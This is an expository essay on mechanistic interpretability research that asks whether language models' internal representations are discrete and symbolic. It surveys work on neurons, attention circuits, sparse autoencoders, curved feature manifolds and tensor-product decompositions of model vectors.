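If the scores of two positions differ by 0.5, the attention head blends the positions 62 to 38. If they differ by 6, it takes 99.75% from the higher-scoring one. Concentrating the weight on one position is harder in longer texts. If 100 other positions each score 6 points lower than the best one, the best one gets only 80% of the weight, and it needs a lead of 10 points to get 99.5%.

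### Neurons, heads and a circuit

Boleda, who sees language models as a synthesis of symbolic and continuous approaches, collects evidence that trained networks use this ability. In 2019 Anthony Bau and colleagues edited single neurons in a translation network with a pre-transformer architecture. The network translated "supported" in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into French as "a appuyé", in the past tense. Changing one neuron's value at that word changed the translation to the present tense, "appuie". A similar edit changed the Spanish for "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados".

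In the Spanish example, "parte" is always feminine, so the network could produce a masculine phrase only by switching to another noun, "partido", which means a political party. In a symbolic grammar, gender is a fixed property of the noun, but this neuron seems to push the output toward masculine wording strongly enough to change the meaning. Bau and colleagues also found that gender and number were spread over more neurons than tense.

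Some attention heads track a single grammatical relation. BERT, a 2018 language model that reads the text on both sides of a word, has a head that links possessives to their nouns. In "many employees are working at its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", the head's attention from "its" is concentrated on "plant", although five other tokens lie between them. At most other words, the head attends to a marker that separates passages, and Kevin Clark and colleagues interpreted this as the head doing nothing. But another BERT head spreads its attention broadly, with no clear pattern.

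The GPT-2 circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by dropping the repeated name combines several such heads:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record in the residual stream that the name is a repeat.
2. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") read this record. What they write changes the query vectors of the next group of heads, so that "John" gets a lower score.
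3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it towards the output.

Every vector in this process is continuous, but the circuit is nearly discrete in that each group of heads has a recognizable function and the last step comes close to choosing one name. If the two names had equal scores, the name movers would copy a blend of both. Jack Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in a larger version of GPT-2.

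### From neurons to directions

These neurons and heads are hand-picked examples, and a model has so many neurons that a search for one related to tense is likely to find something. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether single neurons are meaningful in general. A residual stream vector is a point in a space whose axes are the neurons. Rotating all the axes together keeps the distances between points the same but changes what each axis measures. If individual neurons had no special meaning, randomly rotated axes would be as informative as the original ones.

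De Varda and colleagues matched each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in another, then compared the two neurons' responses to new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original neurons and 0.25 after a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of many. The original neurons had a similarly small advantage in all 12 models tested, which had up to 3 billion parameters. When the researchers searched for the best possible rotation, the match was far better. So neurons carry some meaning of their own, but most of the meaningful structure lies along directions that combine many neurons.

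This fits the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide into two claims. One is that a model represents each feature of a text along a single direction. The other is that the model's state is a sum of a small number of these features:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,a_i$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present and is zero for most features. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the sum might include directions for tennis, for each player, for England and for a decisive victory.

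A model can have more features than its vectors have numbers. This is superposition, and it works because few features are present at once. Take three features in a space of only two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

$$a_1=(1,\,0),\quad a_2=(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),\quad a_3=(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$$

The dot product of the vector with a feature's direction measures that feature. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the method still works. But if all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

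The first number in this space, which is the activation of one neuron, also changes with all three features. Someone who studied that neuron alone would find that it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this polysemanticity.

Researchers try to recover the separate features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained on another network's activations. It computes a long list of feature strengths *z* from an activation vector *x*, then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

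$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *D* to keep the rebuilt vector close to *x* and most feature strengths at zero. The columns of *D* are the feature directions, and together they form a dictionary that can have millions of entries. Many features are easy to interpret, such as "trade tariffs" or "comments in source code". Features are discrete in that each is either on or off for a given text, though a feature that is on can be weak or strong.

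### Forcing a network to use discrete codes

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave a transformer a "codebook" of learned vectors, called codes, at many points in the network. At each of these points, the network finds the *k* codes most similar to its activation vector and passes on their sum instead of the original vector. Each code is therefore either included or left out, with no weaker or stronger settings, and the sum carries only the choice of codes.

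In one experiment, the model had to predict sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could be followed by ten others. Tamkin and colleagues measured how often the model generated a permitted next state:

| Codebooks at | Active codes (*k*) | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward networks | 1 | 63.7% |
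| Attention heads and feed-forward networks | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward networks | 128 | 95.8% |

The most strictly discrete model, with codebooks everywhere and one active code, lost about a third of its permitted moves. With 128 active codes, it did almost as well as the original. But choosing 128 codes from a codebook of 20,000 allows more than 10<sup>300</sup> combinations, so discreteness was no longer much of a constraint.

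The codes had clear roles. In the one-code model, some codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97%, compared with 70% for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced one state's feed-forward codes with another's, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state.

They also added codebooks to the attention heads of a 410-million-parameter model that they trained on Wikipedia. With eight active codes per head, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as a continuous model with 160 million parameters. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, switching on the codes associated with dragons raised the share of its stories that mentioned a dragon from 2.5% to 65%.

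These results show that training can turn a continuous network into a largely discrete one with a moderate loss in performance. They don't show that the original network was discrete, because Tamkin and colleagues continued training the whole network after adding the codebooks. In early trials that trained only the codes, performance was much worse. This suggests that the original network relied on information that the codes discarded, although better codes might have kept more of it.

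### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues question the claim that each feature lies along a single direction. They searched for features that need at least two dimensions, meaning that no rotation splits them into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test, since each can vary independently of the other. In GPT-2 and another model, Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months. If Monday is day 0, day *d* is roughly at

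$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Then they moved the model's representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday problems right, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

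The weekday circle looks discrete because the original prompts named only whole days. The seven days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the first fell closer to Sunday and the second closer to Tuesday.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report similar curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface on which nearby points have similar meanings. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually. This is weaker evidence than the "very early" phrases, because even a nearly discrete network changes gradually when its activations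 move in small enough steps. The stronger evidence is that ordinary text produces the points in between.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. In one test prompt, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line.

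Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed the model's prediction about the line break accordingly. Deleting those six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens.

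A curve lets the model represent the counts without giving each one its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions. With a single straight line, the model would have to pack the counts close together or use very long vectors for the high ones. A curve also makes it easy to compare two quantities. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product is then largest when the line of text is nearly full. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line, the dot product would multiply the two numbers and would not peak near the limit.

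This mechanism is approximate, unlike a counter in a computer program. After the model's early layers, estimates of the count from its activations are typically off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the line break by inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length. That string marks positions in records of code changes, and it drew attention away from the previous line break in heads that normally attend to it. The process still ends in a choice between two options, to break the line or not.

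### Features that split and return

A sparse autoencoder also finds the character count, but represents it as ten separate features. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. So the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same vectors. Gurnee and colleagues consider both valid, but they say the features carry a "complexity tax", because a single rotation of the curve becomes a long list of interactions between features.

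Dictionaries of different sizes often contain different features, which we would not expect if features were the model's real units. A small dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with "a", while a larger one has features for "ab", "ap" and "as" but none that covers every "a" word. Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which a dictionary covers a curve by giving each feature a short stretch of it. A larger dictionary can divide the curve into shorter stretches. A curve can also be divided in more than one way, which would explain why two training runs on the same data can produce different features.

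Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that internal representations are discrete. They prove that if a certain form of the linear representation hypothesis holds, a model's vectors are built from a unique set of "atomic" features, and larger dictionaries should recover more of them. Features that split should therefore reappear once the dictionary is large enough.

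To explain splitting, they suppose that a model has separate features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for only one feature learns a blend that responds to any pet. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn each feature separately.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For the letter "a", they measured how often the dictionary's general "a" feature responded to words with particular beginnings:

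| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature split and then reappeared, as predicted. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had close matches in every larger dictionary trained.

This is good evidence that splitting isn't always a sign of a continuous curve. But features that recur aren't necessarily discrete units. Gurnee and colleagues found that the character-count features recur in dictionaries of different sizes, even though they are stretches of a curve. Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce curves if their strengths vary together, and show that small sets of features recover the curved arrangements of dates and colours. If both are right, neither a curve nor stable features are enough to show whether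 a representation is discrete. Peng and colleagues have yet to test their theory on the residual stream of a model that generates text.

### What the method contributes

Some of the apparent discreteness comes from the tools. When Peng and colleagues let their smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared, so the split in that case came from a setting of the autoencoder.

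A method that can return only discrete features will do so for any data. If activations were spread evenly around a circle, a sparse autoencoder limited to one or two features at a time would place features around the circle, each covering an arc, and they would look like separate concepts. The method in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) goes further, assigning each activation to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Such a list can be a useful summary, but the method would also divide continuous data, such as thermometer readings, into categories.

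Accurate reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones that also learn from labels for known concepts. Both reconstructed the activations well, but the features from the ordinary ones matched the known concepts less closely.

Probes can also mislead. A probe is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe for the character count explained 98.5% of the variation, even though the counts lie on a curve rather than a straight line. The probe fits well because the curve advances steadily in one direction. A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

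Researchers can edit a model's activations to test whether it uses a representation. To find out whether the representation is discrete, they also need to look at the activations for a wide range of inputs. If Engels and colleagues had looked only at the seven weekday names, they would have had good reason to call the model's representation of weekdays discrete.

### Why discreteness is not enough

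A representation can be perfectly discrete without being a symbol. A thermostat's switch has two separate states, but nobody would say that it reasons with symbols. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the classical view, in which symbols stand for things and the mind reasons by manipulating them. Discreteness does little to make a state stand for something or to make it part of a reasoning process.

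Discrete representations aren't always built from reusable parts. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiment with an artificial machine, the model had codes for single states and also codes for a particular digit following a particular state. There were 686 possible pairs of this kind, whereas a system that combined one code for the state with one for the digit would need only 110 codes. The model could use only one code at a time in each codebook, so it couldn't represent a pair as two codes side by side. This restriction made its representations discrete, but it also discouraged the model from building them out of reusable parts.

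The weekday circle also lacks the arbitrariness of symbols. Newell and Simon required that any symbol can stand for anything, and a symbolic program would work equally well if "Tuesday" and "Friday" traded places throughout. On the circle, Tuesday's vector has to lie between Monday's and Wednesday's, because the model uses those positions to work out its answers. Even if the model could represent only whole days, the vector would represent a day by its position, like the hand of a clock, rather than by an arbitrary name.

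## Replacing a model's representations with symbolic structures

If a language model's vectors have symbolic structure, an equation should be able to build them from fillers, such as "cats", and roles, such as "subject". In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy and colleagues fit such equations to many networks. The equations are tensor products, which multiply each filler's vector by its role's vector and add up the results. The researchers then replace the networks' vectors with the equations' vectors and count how often the networks still give the right answer.

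The method is called DISCOVER. *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks* describes an earlier version, called the Tensor Product Decomposition Network, that was used on much smaller models.

### An equation for a list-reversing network

The simplest case is a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the letters and compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, sees only that vector and writes out the reversed list. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies from different random starting points, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The 64 numbers must therefore record which letters are in the list and where they are, but they look like noise to a person. The method has four steps:

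1. **Choose fillers and roles.** The fillers are the letters. The roles are a guess about how the network records position, such as "first", "second" and "third".
2. **Fit the equation.** Each letter and each role gets a vector of 20 numbers. Multiplying a letter by its role gives a table of 400 numbers. The equation adds the tables for all the letters, and one linear transformation turns the total into 64 numbers. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors and the transformation until the result is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list.
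3. **Swap the vectors.** For each test list, the decoder receives the equation's vector instead of the encoder's.
4. **Count correct answers.** An answer counts only if the whole reversed list is right.

The fitting uses 50,000 of about 321 million possible lists, so the equation can't succeed by memorizing them. The fitting also uses no feedback from the decoder. If the decoder can decode the equation's vectors, it is because they resemble the encoder's vectors in the ways that affect its output.

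### Why the choice of roles can make the test fail

McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles. For the list Q M Z C, they are:

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
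| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder got at least 99.98% of lists right in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles and roles with no order did badly. This makes sense for reversal, because the decoder has to write the last letter in the list first.

Left-to-right roles can fail because they place strict conditions on the vectors. Writing *E* for the vector of a list, they require that

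$$E(\text{Q M Z})-E(\text{Q S})+E(\text{V S})=E(\text{V M Z})$$

Subtracting Q S takes out "Q in 1st place" and "S in 2nd place". Adding V S puts S back and puts V in 1st place. The same relation has to hold for any letters. With right-to-left roles it doesn't hold in general, because Q is third from last in Q M Z but second from last in Q S. A neural network's vectors don't have to obey either set of conditions, so a good fit is informative.

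Bidirectional roles always did better than roles based on neighbours, even though there are only 21 bidirectional roles and 729 based on neighbours. Their advantage therefore can't come from having more roles, which would give the equation more numbers to adjust.

The result extended beyond reversal and recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues tested four network designs, including transformers, on copying, reversing and interleaving letters. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations and above 99% in the rest. Copying networks mostly favoured left-to-right roles, and reversing networks right-to-left ones. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, roles with no order also worked fairly well. So the networks seem to learn a structure that suits the task.

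### Sentences in seven language models

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the first position where a vector can encode the whole sentence. They studied seven models with public weights, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-OSS-20b.

To check that the full stop's vector holds the whole sentence, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it got every word right at every layer they examined. For lists of three to five nouns, it reproduced the whole list more than 85% of the time in most cases. For sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", it typically reproduced the whole sentence more than 50% of the time.

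They then gave this transformer vectors from a fitted equation. It still made no mistakes on simple sentences with subject, verb and object roles, and it did about as well on lists as it had with the model's own vectors. On complex sentences, it did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own, a result that is central to the argument for limitivism.

For complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject". This remained true when McCoy and colleagues trained new transformers to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. The full stop's representation is therefore closer to a numbered list of words than to a linguist's tree diagram. A numbered list still has fillers and roles, but another part of the model has to determine who did what to whom.

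These experiments also don't show whether the language model itself ever reads the sentence from the full stop, because a new network was trained to do the reading.

### Six tasks in one model

To test whether a language model uses such structures, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b do six tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
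| Arithmetic | 7 + -6 * 3 | -11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | `change(y)`, where `change` adds "Q" to the front of a list and `y` is S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive voice | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tutor. | The detective who recommends the astronauts recognizes the tutor. |
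| Questions | The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician. | Would the professor who the painter will encourage visit the musician? |

The model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and over 96% on each of the other tasks.

This time the equations had to produce a vector for every token of the problem at each of the model's 25 layers. In the most successful version, a token's vector describes that token and all earlier ones. For "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" is a sum of five terms, one for each word. The role of "spy" in that sum is roughly "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". In the vector at "helped", its role is "subject noun, as seen from the verb".

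With these vectors in place of its own, GPT-OSS did almost as well as before on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Roles designed for the task beat general ones based on word order on every task, though only slightly on the three language tasks. Equations in which each vector described only its own token did worse, so the model's vectors evidently carry information about earlier tokens as well.

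McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's representation of the arithmetic problem, but not its method of solving it. Their equation adds up a separate contribution from each number in the problem, and such a sum cannot in general equal the product of two numbers. The equation therefore supplies the numbers and their positions, and GPT-OSS still has to do the multiplication when it generates the answer.

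### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector really is a sum of role–filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the others alone. Take the problem -2 + 3 * -4, whose answer is -14. To turn the 3 into an 8, McCoy and colleagues start from GPT-OSS's own vector *h* and compute

$$h' = h - W(f_3\otimes r) + W(f_8\otimes r)$$

Here *f*₃ and *f*₈ are the fitted vectors for the two numbers, *r* is the 3's role, and *W* is the fitted linear transformation. They make this edit in all the layers at the 3 and every later token, using the appropriate role each time. Earlier tokens need no edit because the model computed their vectors before it reached the 3. If the edit works, the model should change its answer to -34, as if the problem had been -2 + 8 * -4. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time.

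Editing a vector in this way gives stronger evidence than replacing the whole vector, because the edited vector still contains everything in the original that the equation doesn't capture. If the model had also stored the 3 in some other form and used that, the answer would have stayed at -14.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each. Some replaced one item with another, and others moved an item to a different role:

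| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Change which variable the function receives | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

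The average over all 31 kinds was 90.3%. Nearly all the edits in the table did better than that, so some of the others must have done noticeably worse.

Since word order worked almost as well as grammar for the language tasks, these edits might have moved words along a line without affecting any grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian."
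- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian."

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical roles. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would work equally well on the other. Instead, matching edits always worked and mismatched ones never did. The contrast was sometimes weaker with relative clauses. In the least clear case, matching edits worked 98–100% of the time and mismatched ones 39–61%. So GPT-OSS does represent grammatical roles, but unlike a program that stores words under purely grammatical labels, it seems to mix them with word order to a degree that depends on the sentence.

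### Pairs the equation has never seen

A network could pass all these tests by using an unrelated vector for each filler-role pair, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. If the filler and role vectors are large enough, a tensor product equation can imitate this scheme by learning every pair separately.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs of a letter and a place out of the data used to fit the equation. For example, the data might include lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place, but no list with C in third place. The equation can then predict the vector for a list with C in third place only if the network combines letters and places in a consistent way.

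They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W and the equation was fitted to lists that never had A first, C third or D fourth. Even if the network used an unrelated vector for every pair of letter and position, it might be possible to place M, Q and W correctly and to know that A, C and D are left over. Guessing the order of those three would then succeed one time in six. With *n* unseen pairs, the baseline is a 1/*n*! chance of success.

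McCoy and colleagues also checked the test on two networks whose structure they knew. One had a tensor product encoder, and the other had an encoder that gave every pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, but when the pairs were unseen it succeeded on the tensor product network and failed completely on the other.

Most of the trained networks passed. Among the small ones, only the standard transformer that interleaved letters did not clearly beat the baseline. All seven language models passed when tested on their full-stop vectors, except in some cases at the first layer. In tuning runs on three of these models, with five unseen pairs in each input, accuracy was 86–90%, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

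Those scores depended on a penalty that discouraged the equation from using more dimensions than it needed. Without the penalty, they were 0%. This doesn't undermine the result, because the penalty affects only the equation. It can help to find consistent structure in the model's vectors but can't create it.

GPT-OSS passed five of the six tasks and failed arithmetic. In tuning runs with two unseen number-position pairs, it scored 43% on arithmetic, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have a separate code for each number in each position, which would require only 57 codes for 19 numbers in three positions. This could explain the low score, and also why edits to arithmetic problems worked so well, since the equation used for those edits had been fitted to all the pairs. But the low score could also be due to noise, and the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks reusable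 codes for numbers.

### What a good fit leaves open

The experimenter has to supply the roles. For the coding task, for example, McCoy and colleagues designed roles using their own knowledge of how programs work. If a set of roles fails, the network may have no role–filler structure, or it may use roles that nobody thought of. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a version of the method can learn the roles itself, but McCoy and colleagues didn't use that version on language models.

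A successful equation may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. Bidirectional roles would fit a network that counted only from the left, because the equation could give no weight to the position counted from the right. So the experiments are better evidence that these networks use roles of some kind than that they use the particular roles in the equation. Other schemes for combining vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are also special cases of the equation, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme a network uses.

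The inputs were also narrow. The arithmetic problems always had three numbers, and a small set of templates generated the sentences. Ordinary text has idioms, ambiguity and half-finished thoughts, and the best roles for representing it may be much less obvious.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Enyan and McCoy fitted such equations to sentences of the form "The actor will see the chef" in three language models. The equations explained only 64–74% of the variation in the full-stop vectors, compared with 90–94% for three models designed to turn a sentence into a single vector. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, but it is also useful for a language model to store other information at a full stop, such as clues about what comes next.

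Even so, one fitted equation was enough to build several standard interpretability tools without training each one separately. Researchers normally train one probe to identify the subject of a sentence and another to identify the object. Enyan and McCoy derived both from the same set of word vectors by changing only the role. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the derived probes were 99.7% accurate for subjects and 98.3% for objects, almost as good as trained ones. This suggests that ordinary probes may work by reading different roles of one shared structure.

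McCoy is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent tests of the hypothesis. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), by another group, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, looks for the same kind of structure. Their probes read fillers and roles out of a model's vectors, whereas DISCOVER tries to rebuild the vectors from fillers and roles. Reading them out is an easier test to pass, because fillers and roles could be a small part of what a vector contains.

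Finally, DISCOVER describes the vectors but not the process that creates them. Transformers have no component that computes tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues don't suggest that transformers compute them in some hidden way. Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system requires both expressions and processes that create and modify them. A model could pass every test in this section and still fit Chalmers's suggestion that language models have structured representations but subsymbolic computation.

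### The case for limitivism

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results count against eliminativism, because networks with no built-in symbols developed symbolic structure and depend on it. They also reject implementationalism, because the structure is only approximate. They conclude that limitivism, the position in between, is most likely right.

The argument against eliminativism is fairly strong. If the equations were only a convenient summary, as an eliminativist could say, they wouldn't normally let someone subtract a 3, add an 8 and get the right new answer. It would also be surprising if they predicted vectors for combinations left out of the fitting. A better reply is to limit the claim to the tasks tested, all of which have exact rules. Connectionists can also accept much of the evidence. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, which sets out a connectionist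 view, holds that people and networks can learn to internalize approximations of external symbol systems by using them. That view would predict approximate symbols inside a trained network, at least for arithmetic and code.

The weaker half of the argument against implementationalism is that edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only 90.3% of the time. A failed edit may mean that the model's symbols are imprecise, but it may also mean that the experimenter chose slightly wrong roles or that the equation fitted badly. Some failures could be ordinary mistakes, since GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of syllogisms wrong without any edits.

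The other part rests on the complex sentences. The separate transformer perfectly reconstructed 71% of them from GPT-OSS's own full-stop vectors in the middle layer. It perfectly reconstructed 96% from the equation's vectors, although it had trained only on GPT-OSS's. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS's vectors follow the role–filler structure imperfectly, and that the transformer learned to rely on this structure and so did better when the equation supplied a clean version.

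This is good evidence that the role–filler structure is there, because nothing else would have led the transformer to learn it. But it's weaker evidence that the model's symbols are approximate. The equation builds its vector from the correct words of the sentence, not from GPT-OSS's vector. If GPT-OSS's vector has lost an adjective by the full stop, the equation restores it at full strength. That loss alone wouldn't show that the symbols are approximate, because a symbol system with limited memory could lose adjectives too.

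The equation also removes anything in the vector that isn't part of its description of the sentence. For example, GPT-OSS's predictions about the next sentence would be useful to GPT-OSS but noise to a transformer trained to recover words. A vector could contain an exact symbolic record along with other information.

To decide between the two positions, researchers would need to know which sentences produce errors. If the errors occur mainly in long sentences, a memory limit would explain them. If the transformer confuses "physicist" with "chemist" more often than with "sailor", that would favour limitivism. McCoy and colleagues leave the nature of the deviations to future work, but suspect that some help networks combine exact structure with the statistical side of language.

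### Compositional codes without compositional generalization

Networks often fail on new combinations of fillers and roles, as Kim and Linzen's networks did with "hedgehog" as an object. These failures are puzzling if networks represent fillers and roles separately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

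They illustrate this with word2vec, a 2013 system that learns one vector for each word. In a well-known result, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to the vector for "queen":

$$v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{man}}+v_{\text{woman}}\approx v_{\text{queen}}$$

Later work questioned how well such sums hold. If they do hold, the vectors have a compositional structure, with something like a royal part and a female part. But word2vec is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design links one entry to another. The pattern exists because training adjusted each entry separately until it fitted the way people use the word. If the training text had never contained "queen", training would never have moved its entry to the right place. An observer could still use the pattern in the other words to work out where "queen" ought to be, but word2vec has no mechanism for doing so.

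The example proves that compositional codes don't guarantee compositional generalization, but it may not explain the failures of transformers. A transformer starts from the same vector for "hedgehog" wherever the word appears, and it applies the same weights to every noun. So it has some basis for handling "hedgehog" as an object, whereas word2vec has none for a missing word.

In the test on unseen pairs, McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs from the equation but not from the networks. GPT-OSS's training data almost certainly included sentences with each of the test nouns as subject and as object. The equation's predictions were therefore like those of the observer in the thought experiment who works out where "queen" should be, and their success shows that the codes for familiar combinations follow a consistent pattern. A direct test would withhold a combination from the network's training,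 then compare the network's vector for it with the one the equation predicts. If the two differed, researchers could substitute the equation's vector and see whether the network then gave the right answer.

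## How models bind variables and apply abstract rules

Tensor product equations describe what a model's vectors contain, but not the processes that create and act on those contents. One of the first of these processes that researchers worked out in detail, in 2021 and 2022, was the induction head, an attention head that completes a repeated pattern by copying.

### Copying a repeated pattern

Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and it takes two heads to do so:

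1. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "Sally" now also holds the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Aunt". It therefore attends to "Sally" and copies it towards the output.

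The later head is the induction head. It doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measuring how much each head attends to the token that came next the first time. But the match has to be between identical tokens, so an induction head can't solve this puzzle:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
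```

The third item on each line repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". The text ends with "^", and copying any of the tokens that followed "^" earlier ("ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe") would give the wrong answer.

### Three stages in Llama 3.1

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads, solves puzzles like the one above. That puzzle follows the pattern ABA. Others follow ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to study how seven-month-old infants learn rules. Yang and colleagues filled the patterns with random tokens, so knowing which words usually go together did not help. Given two complete lines as examples, the model solved 95% of 2,000 puzzles.

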